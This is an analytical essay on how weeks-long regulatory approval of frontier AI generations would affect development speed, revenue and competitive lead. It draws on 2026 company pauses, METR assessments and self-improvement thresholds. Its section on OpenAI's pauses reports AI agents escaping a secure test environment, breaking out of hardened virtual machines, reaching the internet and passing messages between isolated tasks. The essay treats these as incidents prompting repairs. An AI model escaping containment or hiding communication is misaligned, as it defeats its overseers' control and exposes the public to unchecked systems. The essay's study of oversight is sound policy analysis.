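| New whole number in the name | 1 | 7% |
| New pretraining run | 1 to 3 | 7% to 19% |
| Capability jump | 2 to 4 | 13% to 24% |
| More than 10^26 operations (Anthropic only) | 0 to 4 | 0% to 24% |
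| Every newly named release | 9 or 10 | 41% to 43% |

The last row overstates the delay. Many named releases are small or specialized versions that no later model depends on, so delaying them doesn't delay the next generation. If Google had submitted Carbon and its two adaptations together, one four-week review could have covered all three. But these releases would fill the board's queue and make the important reviews take longer. A team that took two weeks over each launch would have needed 56 weeks for the 28 launches in 2026, and only 48 weeks of the year had passed by 5 December.

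A law could also require more than one approval per generation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes Amodei's proposal as requiring a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, not only at release. The proposal requires assessments rather than approvals, but if a board had to approve the start of both training and internal use, and each approval added four weeks, a 26-week generation would take 34 weeks. Development would be 24% slower, compared with 13% slower with one approval.

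### Unreleased models and unnamed updates

A count of public releases misses models that a company keeps for itself, such as Anthropic's three internal models from August, September and November 2026. A rule triggered by release would have required no approvals for these models, but Anthropic's own 14-day wait could apply to all three if each advanced the frontier.

If those three models are separate generations, they came about six or seven weeks apart, and losing two weeks on each would slow development by at most about a quarter, since researchers could still use the older model during the wait. But the models may instead be stages of one long training process, in which case it would be odd to call them three generations. We can't tell which from the dates alone, but an inspector with access to the company's training records could.

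While Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, its release count could fall to zero even as its internal models keep improving. The Straits Times reports that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which shows that internal use has identifiable stages that a rule could refer to.

Models also change without getting a new name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 that made its answers easier to read and better paced. That update would not justify a four-week review. But a developer can use the same continued post-training to make a model better at research or hacking, and a rule that requires approval only for newly named models would exempt that update too.

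Small updates add up, as small delays do. Suppose a law requires approval for a 20% improvement on some agreed measure, and a developer releases four updates that each improve the model by 5%. None reaches 20% on its own, but together they make the model about 22% better. The law can prevent this by requiring each version to be compared with the last one the board approved. That would still require a measure that remains meaningful as models improve, and many tests stop being useful once models score near the top. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

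### The incentive to relabel

Companies now have commercial reasons to describe a modest improvement as a new generation. A rule that delayed any model with that label by several weeks would give them a reason to present a true new generation as an update.

Developers could avoid review without lying. OpenAI released its newly pretrained model of spring 2026 as GPT-5.5, and nothing obliged it to choose a larger number. If only a new whole-number version had required approval, the company could have trained and released that model without review. A trigger based on new pretraining runs is harder to avoid by renaming, but a developer could resume an old run with more data and argue that it hadn't started a new one. With a computation threshold, the developer could stop just below the limit or divide the work into smaller runs.

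Regulators can close some of these gaps by counting all the computation behind a model, including the earlier model it started from and any models that generated its training data. This makes it harder to avoid review by splitting a training run. But it also puts every update to a large model above the threshold, so regulators still have to decide how much additional training requires a new approval. If they require one after 10% more computation, a developer that trains continuously might need a decision every few weeks. If they require one only after 100% more, a lot of reinforcement learning could happen between reviews.

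A developer can also reduce the number of approvals honestly, by making each generation larger. If it combines two 26-week generations into one that takes 52 weeks, a four-week approval slows development by 7% instead of 13%. The board then makes half as many decisions, but each covers a jump twice as large, and tests of the current model are a poorer guide to what the next one will do.

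## What happens if AI makes generations shorter?

If AI models speed up the work of building their successors, the generation interval T gets shorter. A net delay D that stays at four weeks then takes up a larger share of that interval.

| Interval without approval | Interval with a four-week delay | Share spent waiting | Generations a year, without and with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 30 weeks | 13% | 2 and 1.7 |
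| 12 weeks | 16 weeks | 25% | 4.3 and 3.3 |
| 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 50% | 13 and 6.5 |
| 1 week | 5 weeks | 80% | 52 and 10.4 |

To keep the share at 13%, the delay would have to shrink along with the interval, to 13 days for a 12-week generation and about four days for a four-week one. If it stays at four weeks, a developer can never get through more than 13 generations a year, however fast the building becomes. (These are shares of time. The developer loses less progress than time if research continues during the wait.)

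### OpenAI's four-week generation

OpenAI's safety rules already include an example of a four-week generation. Its Preparedness Framework lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the second version, from April 2025. A model reaches the "critical" threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it causes a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies a 2024 generation of about 20 weeks. Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

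The post's main objection is that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, how to tell that two improvements are equivalent, or how long "several months" is. OpenAI's own example, the step from o1 to o3, illustrates the problem. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in early December. It announced o3 later that month and released it in April 2025. Depending on which dates count, the step took between 2 and 31 weeks, and a fifth of that is between three days and six weeks.

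Another objection is that the threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, a developer working at five times the 2024 pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to act. (The post says roughly three years.) The post also notes that OpenAI used no outside evaluators for self-improvement when it assessed GPT-5.5, although it used them for biological and hacking risks.

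The suggested replacement is to halt when a model can complete tasks that take a person two months, as measured by METR. This threshold is more concrete but probably no easier to measure, because two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and METR already distrusted its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol above 270 hours.

An approval requirement could also keep OpenAI below its own threshold even if its models could do research fast enough to cross it. If the company could build a generation in four weeks but each one then waited four weeks for approval, generations would arrive every eight weeks, which is two-fifths of the 2024 time. Anyone using a threshold like this alongside an approval requirement should subtract the time spent waiting.

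### Faster progress or shorter generations?

The version of Anthropic's threshold that took effect in July requires capabilities to be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly be the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it.

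For that study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

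That figure depends a lot on the method. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, in which case AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the cause.

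The index measures how fast capability rises, not how often new generations arrive. If generations came every 13 weeks instead of every 26 and each brought the same gain in capability, a four-week delay would take up 24% of the schedule instead of 13%. If they still came every 26 weeks but each brought twice the gain, the share would stay at 13%, though each week of waiting would hold back twice as much progress. METR published no figures for the separate stages of training, so we can't tell which of these happened.

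It is also uncertain whether the acceleration will continue. The forum user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning training a year later, in which case there is no reason to expect another doubling.

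Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump with Mythos could explain the public models on their own, but that Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend. This is good evidence against a single jump, but weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting faster trend.

OpenAI's pretraining loss is a measure of how much models improve from one generation to the next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026, and left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The line is much steeper after February, which shows that pretrained models improved more per year, but not how many training runs that took.

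gw estimates that five to six months (22 to 26 weeks) passed between OpenAI's pretrained model of March 2026 and the one behind GPT-6.2, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. OpenAI's steps may therefore have become larger without becoming more frequent. But if GPT-6 had its own pretraining run in between, the average interval was about half as long.

A faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean an equally fast rise in capability either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December on why OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend while two capability indexes do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

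Google DeepMind has offered an explanation for its faster releases but no measurement. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times interview from 29 November with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the lab in August. He linked stronger Gemini models and faster releases to progress in recursive self-improvement. He seems to mean something fairly modest by this, since *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes AI helping scientists design, train and debug the next models, and Kavukcuoglu said human oversight would remain.

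Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), but all except the first, Argon, were based on earlier Gemini models.

Earlier in the year, the release count would have been misleading. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported that the company's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had still not come out. Epoch AI guards against a similar error by drawing its trend lines between successive record-setting models, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

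There is fairly good evidence that capabilities at Anthropic and pretraining at OpenAI are improving faster than before. There is much less evidence that full generations have become shorter.

### What keeps generations from shrinking?

Even if researchers work much faster, new models may not arrive much sooner. In a simple model by Cotra, AI capability grows through two inputs, training computation and better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, she estimates that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. For example, if algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast.

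Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so multiplying the speed of labor alone multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by only the square root of that factor. To allow for uncertainty, she considers algorithmic progress two to three times faster, which requires labor to be four to nine times faster. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the required speed-up in labor is about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally report about twelvefold.

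Under the same model, OpenAI's fivefold threshold looks a long way off. If algorithms supplied half of past growth, they would have to improve nine times as fast for overall progress to go five times as fast, and labor would need to speed up 81-fold. If they supplied two-thirds, labor would need to speed up 49-fold. These figures are very sensitive to the assumption about experiments, and they leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Still, they suggest that a developer short of computers for experiments would struggle to get from a twofold to a fivefold speed-up just by adding AI researchers.

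Training also takes time. A developer that trains every model from scratch for 13 weeks can't produce one every four weeks unless it runs several clusters at once. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, analyzed whether retraining would block a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. He concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not block it. As algorithms improve, a training run needs fewer operations, so developers can use part of the gain to build a stronger model and the rest to finish sooner.

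If each generation of research made training four times as efficient, a developer with a fixed cluster could double the effective compute of each new model and still halve the length of the run. If the first run took 13 weeks, the next would take 6.5 weeks, then 3.25 weeks, and so on. The total would stay below 26 weeks, no matter how many runs there were.

Current progress is well short of the example, in which each fourfold gain takes half as long as the last. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fourfold gain takes about 15 months, or five months at three times that speed. If gains did speed up as in the example, a four-week delay per generation would soon take up most of the schedule, because training runs would get shorter each time while the delay stayed the same. Five generations would take about 45 weeks, including 20 weeks of delay, and ten would take 66, including 40. A fixed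 approval delay therefore sets a minimum time between generations, while retraining only slows a software-driven acceleration.

Developers can also skip retraining by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning, which a rule about new pretraining runs would not cover.

Data centers take even longer, reaching a gigawatt one to 3.6 years after construction starts, which is as long as 13 to 47 four-week generations. Generations that short would therefore have to use computers the developer already had. This seems possible, since METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

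Shorter generations would also remove much of the slack in the schedule. A developer that already has its cluster and is waiting only for a better training recipe may not have four weeks to spare, so four-week reviews that cause no delay today could later delay each generation by four weeks.

Careful testing also takes a minimum amount of time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published the review 16 weeks later, on 5 November, though its staff had arrived only in August and were also working on the larger assessment. A finding that takes 16 weeks can still influence a decision about the next model if generations last 26 weeks, but if they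 last four weeks, Anthropic could have built four more models by then.

OpenAI's threshold has the same problem. Nobody can confirm that a developer has kept up four-week generations for several months until at least three months have passed.

### Does reviewing get faster too?

AI could speed up the review as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect this. AI agents produce detailed logs that can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human employees. Models might build better oversight tools, and people who no longer write routine code would have more time to check it.

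These tools would help more with gathering evidence than with deciding what it means. Suppose a four-week review consists of three weeks of tests and one week in which the board reads the results, asks questions and votes. If AI makes the tests five times as fast, the review takes 1.6 weeks. With four-week generations and no slack, waiting would take up 29% of the schedule instead of 50%. Even if the tests took no time, the board's week would take up 20%.

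Chan and colleagues also give reasons why oversight could become harder. AI research might rely on mathematics that people struggle to follow, or contain errors they are less likely to notice. Companies might employ fewer researchers, and those who remained could lose the detailed knowledge they get from doing the work themselves. Agents would produce more code and experiments per week for people to check. If each generation were also a larger step, a wrong approval would do more damage.

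It's hard to know which effect will be larger. Bodkin and colleagues found a drop in review comments in open-source projects, which fits the pessimistic view. Reviewers under time pressure can keep to the schedule by checking less, so the measured delay stays small because the review has gotten worse.

Faster tests also wouldn't solve the board's staffing problem. With four-week generations, five developers would make 65 submissions a year, up from 20 with 13-week generations. A team that spent two weeks on each submission could review only 26 a year, so the board would need three teams. Some of the work would repeat from one generation to the next, which might save time if the same reviewers stayed, but frequent rotation would make that harder.

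### Measuring the time to build and the time to check

Chan and colleagues want companies to start collecting data on these questions. Some of it should be easy to gather, such as researcher headcount, how the company divides its computation, and a list of what AI agents may do without permission. Other measures would take more work, such as randomized trials comparing people working with and without AI, or reviews of past decisions to see how many errors the company's oversight missed.

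The paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. No single metric measures that gap, but a combination can help show how it is changing. If a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while its reviewers find more defects in AI-written work, the gap is probably widening. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

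Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Each developer would promise not to pass a certain level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Shorter generations would not make this limit obsolete, because it depends on the pretrained model's capability and not on how many models came before it. However, the delay could last much longer than four weeks, since it would continue until that milestone was reached.

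Kaplan welcomes the publication of loss data but objects that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that different tokenizers and data sets produce different scores, which would make companies difficult to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would help but prefer other ways of pacing, partly because developers could game it. They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would be worse than its abilities warranted.

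Developers could show more directly whether reviews were keeping up by publishing, for each generation, how long the model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Build time would run from the start of work specific to that model until it was ready for use, excluding any wait for approval. Review time would run from the first submission to the final decision, with repairs recorded separately. If build time fell from 26 weeks to 4 while review time stayed at 4, the trend would be obvious well before the two were equal.

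Clocks would show a backlog but not how thorough a check was, so the board would also have to publish what it tested and what it left out. A backlog would form if, for example, a company needed approval only for public release and could build a model in four weeks, while the board took six to check one. Every 12 weeks the company would finish three models and the board would clear two, so the number of unreviewed models would grow by one. The company could go on using the unreviewed models internally.

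## What does a delay of a few weeks cost in revenue and in lead over rivals?

A developer that starts late can lose revenue if customers go elsewhere, and part of its lead if rivals keep working. No board has yet delayed a successor run, so most of the evidence comes from companies that delayed themselves.

In the fullest recent case, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

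### What Anthropic is using the time for

Anthropic is putting staff as well as weeks of time into improving security and alignment. Rojas reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users) to alignment and security work indefinitely. More than 100 others are now following them, and Constantin says these include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were.

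January is a checkpoint and not a promised start date, and Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress to begin.

These weeks are for repairs, not for a board's decision, so they don't measure the review time A. They give some idea of how much a developer loses by starting six weeks late, but they probably exaggerate the loss, because a developer waiting for a decision could keep its best capability researchers on their existing work, whereas Anthropic moved many of its own.

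Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The earlier arithmetic on late starts gives a similar answer. Suppose the run was planned to last 13 weeks and algorithms improve threefold a year. Six more weeks of research make each day of training about 13% more productive, so the run reaches its planned effective compute in 11.5 weeks. The model is then four and a half weeks late instead of six. The gain is probably smaller because so many people were reassigned.

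This can be consistent with Lifland's estimate that the same delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because he was estimating a later milestone that depends on many models and a lot of other research. One model could be a month late without moving that milestone by more than a few days.

### Did the delay fall at a natural break?

A commenter called Archimedes on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models. If so, it would spend the next weeks on post-training anyway, and could describe an ordinary gap between runs as a pause.

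The known dates are consistent with the delay having had almost no effect. Anthropic's strongest known internal model dates from November, and post-training for a full generation plausibly takes about eight weeks. If that work needed the same chips as the next run until January, the next run could hardly have started sooner.

Two other commenters thought a fake pause would be too risky. Jacob Young expected an insider to blow the whistle, and Afterimage argued that Anthropic would sacrifice trust for a very minor gain. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before the essay came out, so a false statement about its next product could expose it to lawsuits from investors.

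That makes an outright lie unlikely, but Archimedes' explanation could be right even if Amodei told the truth. He could have postponed a run that really was planned for November, at a time when a delay happened to do little harm. The staff moves are better evidence of a real sacrifice, because a natural break between runs gives a company no reason to take senior people off capabilities work. Someone with access to the cluster's records could settle the question by checking what the chips were running in December. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might be able to do that.

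### How far apart are the developers?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table gives delays of two, four and six weeks as shares of leads of different lengths, assuming the developer recovers none of the lost time.

| Lead | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
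|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 46% | 92% | 138% |
| 2 months | 23% | 46% | 69% |
| 3 months | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| 6 months | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| 12 months | 4% | 8% | 12% |

If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a large lead over another American company, and between an eighth and a quarter of a large lead over Chinese developers. "Very substantial" seems fair for the American race and somewhat overstated for the Chinese one. Amodei was describing what the gaps rarely exceed, so the usual lead is shorter and the same delay uses up more of it. But if research during the wait cuts the loss to four and a half weeks, the delay uses up about a third of a three-month lead instead of 46%.

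These gaps are a chief executive's estimates, and he has an interest in making his company's sacrifice look large. The estimates are hard to check because independent testers can mostly compare only released models, while the companies keep stronger ones for themselves.

Public release dates fit what he wrote about American rivals, at least for the two closest. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the same day in September. Other American developers may be further back. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents a great many of its chips to Anthropic, which it probably wouldn't do if xAI were only weeks from taking the lead.

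*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February, and that in October it said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. This suggests that China lags by about eight months, which is within Amodei's range. But the comparison covers only one skill and is Anthropic's own, so it doesn't independently confirm that range.

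The lead over Chinese companies may be growing. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks they are falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) harder. He gives no measurements to support this.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in or shortly before the autumn of 2026. Containment had failed both times, so these pauses were also for repairs, not review.

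Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early signs that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while the company trained smaller models and tested its safeguards.

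The improvements did not prevent a second pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 26 September that agents had got out of a supposedly secure test environment the previous weekend. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (KSL) reported that the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and that it now barred internet access during frontier training.

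OpenAI's own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, has the same date and confirms that frontier training resumed with stronger defenses. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new containment system, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

Fortune's report and OpenAI's announcement are 27 days apart, so the September pause lasted about four weeks. It could have been shorter if training resumed before the announcement, and it lasted at most five weeks if the pause began after the escape. These accounts don't suggest that pretraining stopped.

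The two pauses add up to about six weeks, roughly the length of Anthropic's delay, as RogerDearnaley also points out. If both companies lost about the same amount of progress, neither gained on the other, and Anthropic lost much less of its lead over OpenAI than the table suggests. The comparison is rough, because a halt to reinforcement learning and a late pretraining run affect different models at different times.

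Damage to OpenAI's sales from the August pause is also hard to find. A few weeks later, on 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for the newly launched Astra had strained the company's computers. OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

### Two models held back from sale

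Anthropic has twice kept a finished model off the market for much longer than six weeks. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the company delayed releasing its first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. ChatGPT came out soon afterwards. Amodei thinks Anthropic arguably could have had the moment ChatGPT had, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences".

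Nobody knows how the public would have received Claude in 2022, so the consequences of Anthropic's delay are impossible to measure. Claude might have drawn far less attention than ChatGPT did. But this is the clearest example of a delay that may have changed which company reached a mass market first. The delay didn't ruin Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market listing on record.

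More recently, Anthropic had the Mythos models in February 2026, but until June it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense while it built stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote in October that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The dates for GLM-5.3 give a rough idea of how much of a lead a delay can take away. If a Chinese model caught up at exploiting software flaws in October, Anthropic was eight months ahead counting from February, but ordinary customers could buy the better model for only about four of those months. Its commercial lead in that skill was therefore about half as long as its technical lead. Anthropic could still use Mythos internally from February, so the wait need not have slowed its research.

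Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed by the company's overall record. He says it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. Some of the delays on Amodei's list may therefore not have been voluntary sacrifices.

### Postponed sales and lost customers

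A delay to pretraining takes months to affect sales, because on the earlier timeline a model goes on sale about 35 weeks after pretraining starts. Moving a run from mid-November to the start of January would therefore delay its release from about July 2027 to about September. In the meantime, customers can buy the same models as before. Rojas found that Anthropic had withdrawn nothing and that its November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were still on sale.

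Anthropic's pause on general releases affects revenue much sooner than the late training run does, because it withholds finished or nearly finished models from paying customers. Constantin says some launches have already slipped. Any sales Anthropic loses in early 2027 will therefore more likely result from the release pause than from the late training run.

The company's 2026 filings allow a rough estimate of the amounts. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, according to the securities filing of 2 November that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by some percentage as soon as it came out, and customers simply wait for it, then:

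lost revenue = weeks of delay × weekly revenue × increase from the new model

| Delay to release | 10% increase | 20% increase | 47% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 4 weeks | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 6 weeks | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.7 billion |

The filing doesn't report how much any one model adds to sales, so these percentages are assumptions. The figures in the last column are surely too high, because they assume that a whole quarter's growth came from a single model. Anthropic launched several models in 2026, and some of its growth must have come from new customers for existing models. If a model adds 20% to sales, a six-week delay costs about 9% of one quarter's revenue. Weekly sales may be quite different by the summer of 2027, and the amounts would change in proportion.

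This assumes that customers wait. Customers who wait keep paying for the old model, so the developer loses only the extra they would have spent on the new one, but it loses all the spending of customers who leave. If the new model would raise revenue by 20%, a six-week delay costs $1.6 billion in postponed sales. If customers who account for just 2% of revenue also go to a rival for a year, the developer loses another $1.6 billion.

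The share of customers who would leave over a delay of a few weeks is unknown. Rojas notes that companies have built Anthropic's coding and agent tools deep into their software. That makes switching inconvenient, but it also means customers plan around a predictable release schedule and may resent an unexpected delay. A review with a published deadline would probably drive away fewer customers than one of uncertain length, even if the average wait were the same. Customers are also more likely to leave if a rival launches a clearly better model during the delay.

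Lost revenue overstates the company's loss, because the company would also have had to pay for the computers to serve the extra demand. If it has too few computers to serve more customers, it may lose no sales. A developer in OpenAI's position in September couldn't have served many more subscribers with a better model, although it might have charged more. Delaying pretraining also frees chips to serve existing customers, so it could initially increase revenue.

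### Who else has to wait?

How much of its lead a developer loses depends on whether its rivals face the same delay. Suppose a rule adds four weeks to every generation and the developer recovers none of that time.

If the rule binds only that developer, four-week delays erase a three-month lead over its American rivals by the fourth approval, which takes about two years at 30 weeks per generation. A six-month lead over Chinese developers is gone by the seventh approval, after about four years. If the rule binds all American developers, they keep their positions relative to one another, but their lead over China shrinks just as fast. If it binds every developer in the world, nobody loses ground on average, but people get the benefits of each new model four weeks later.

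If one developer adopts an approval rule, its rivals can follow. Amodei calls this a "race to the top": one company shows that a practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months other companies had adopted their own versions of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties safety measures to what a model can do. If rivals copied an approval rule that quickly, the first developer would be delayed alone for only one model generation.

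But postponing a large training run sets a developer back much more than publishing a policy does. Amodei himself says the leading company has the most influence over the others, so rivals will imitate a developer less if it falls behind by waiting.

At a staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, Siddiqui reports, though a consensus may be difficult to reach. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not only ad hoc decisions to slow down.

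A national law would solve the problem of agreement among American companies, but the delay would not affect them all equally. A developer still waiting for its cluster may lose nothing to a review that delays a rival with everything ready. And if two developers apply on the same day and one team reviews their applications in turn, spending two weeks on each, the second developer waits an extra two weeks, which is 15% of a three-month lead. A board could avoid this by announcing both decisions together, but the first developer would then wait longer for no safety reason.

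The usual objection to a law that covers only American companies is that China could catch up. Amodei shares this concern and rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can slow Chinese developers in other ways, such as tighter chip export controls. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. If export controls delayed a Chinese model generation by four weeks, an American approval rule could delay an American one by four weeks without shrinking the lead.

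A worldwide rule would remove the objection if every country kept to it. But each country would gain most by training in secret while the others waited, so the rule would need inspections that governments trust. The United States and China have so far set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his essay. Letting each other inspect their data centers would be a much bigger step.

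### Do a few weeks decide a race?

If two developers follow the same path and one is six weeks behind, the gap in time stays at six weeks, but the gap in capability grows as progress gets faster. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, six weeks bring as much progress as 12 did before. If AI eventually made research nine times as fast, six weeks would bring about as much progress as a year did at the old pace. A developer with that advantage might find and fix weaknesses, or exploit them, before its rival could detect them.

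A delay is more likely to erase the leader's lead when it has several rivals, because only one of them needs to be close behind. If each of three rivals is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to six months behind, the chance that at least one is within six weeks of the leader is 54%, compared with 23% for a single rival. For a four-week delay and three rivals, the chance is 39%. These odds are only illustrative, but they show why a company might worry about a delay that is short compared with its average lead.

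However, several developers have had delays this long or longer, and none clearly lost to its rivals because of one. Anthropic held back Claude for six months and Mythos for four, and was still a leading company at the end of 2026. OpenAI lost about six weeks of its most advanced reinforcement learning in the same year that it had too few computers to serve all its customers. When companies release new models every few weeks, it is normal for a developer to be second for a month.

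A lead also gets cheaper for rivals to close over time. In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a rival that reaches the same level six months later pays half as much. The leader's higher spending gets it six months of extra sales, but it can't keep rivals out of the market.

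The record may be biased, since a company that lost its chance by a few weeks might never have become well known enough to be included. It also covers only years in which people did most of the research. For those years, it is fairly good evidence that a few weeks rarely decide the outcome.

History is much weaker evidence about a period of rapid recursive self-improvement, which nobody has yet been through. In such a period, the argument that faster progress makes each week of delay matter more is stronger than the argument from history. A developer that could accept a four-week review in 2026 might reasonably refuse the same review a few years later unless its rivals had to wait as well.
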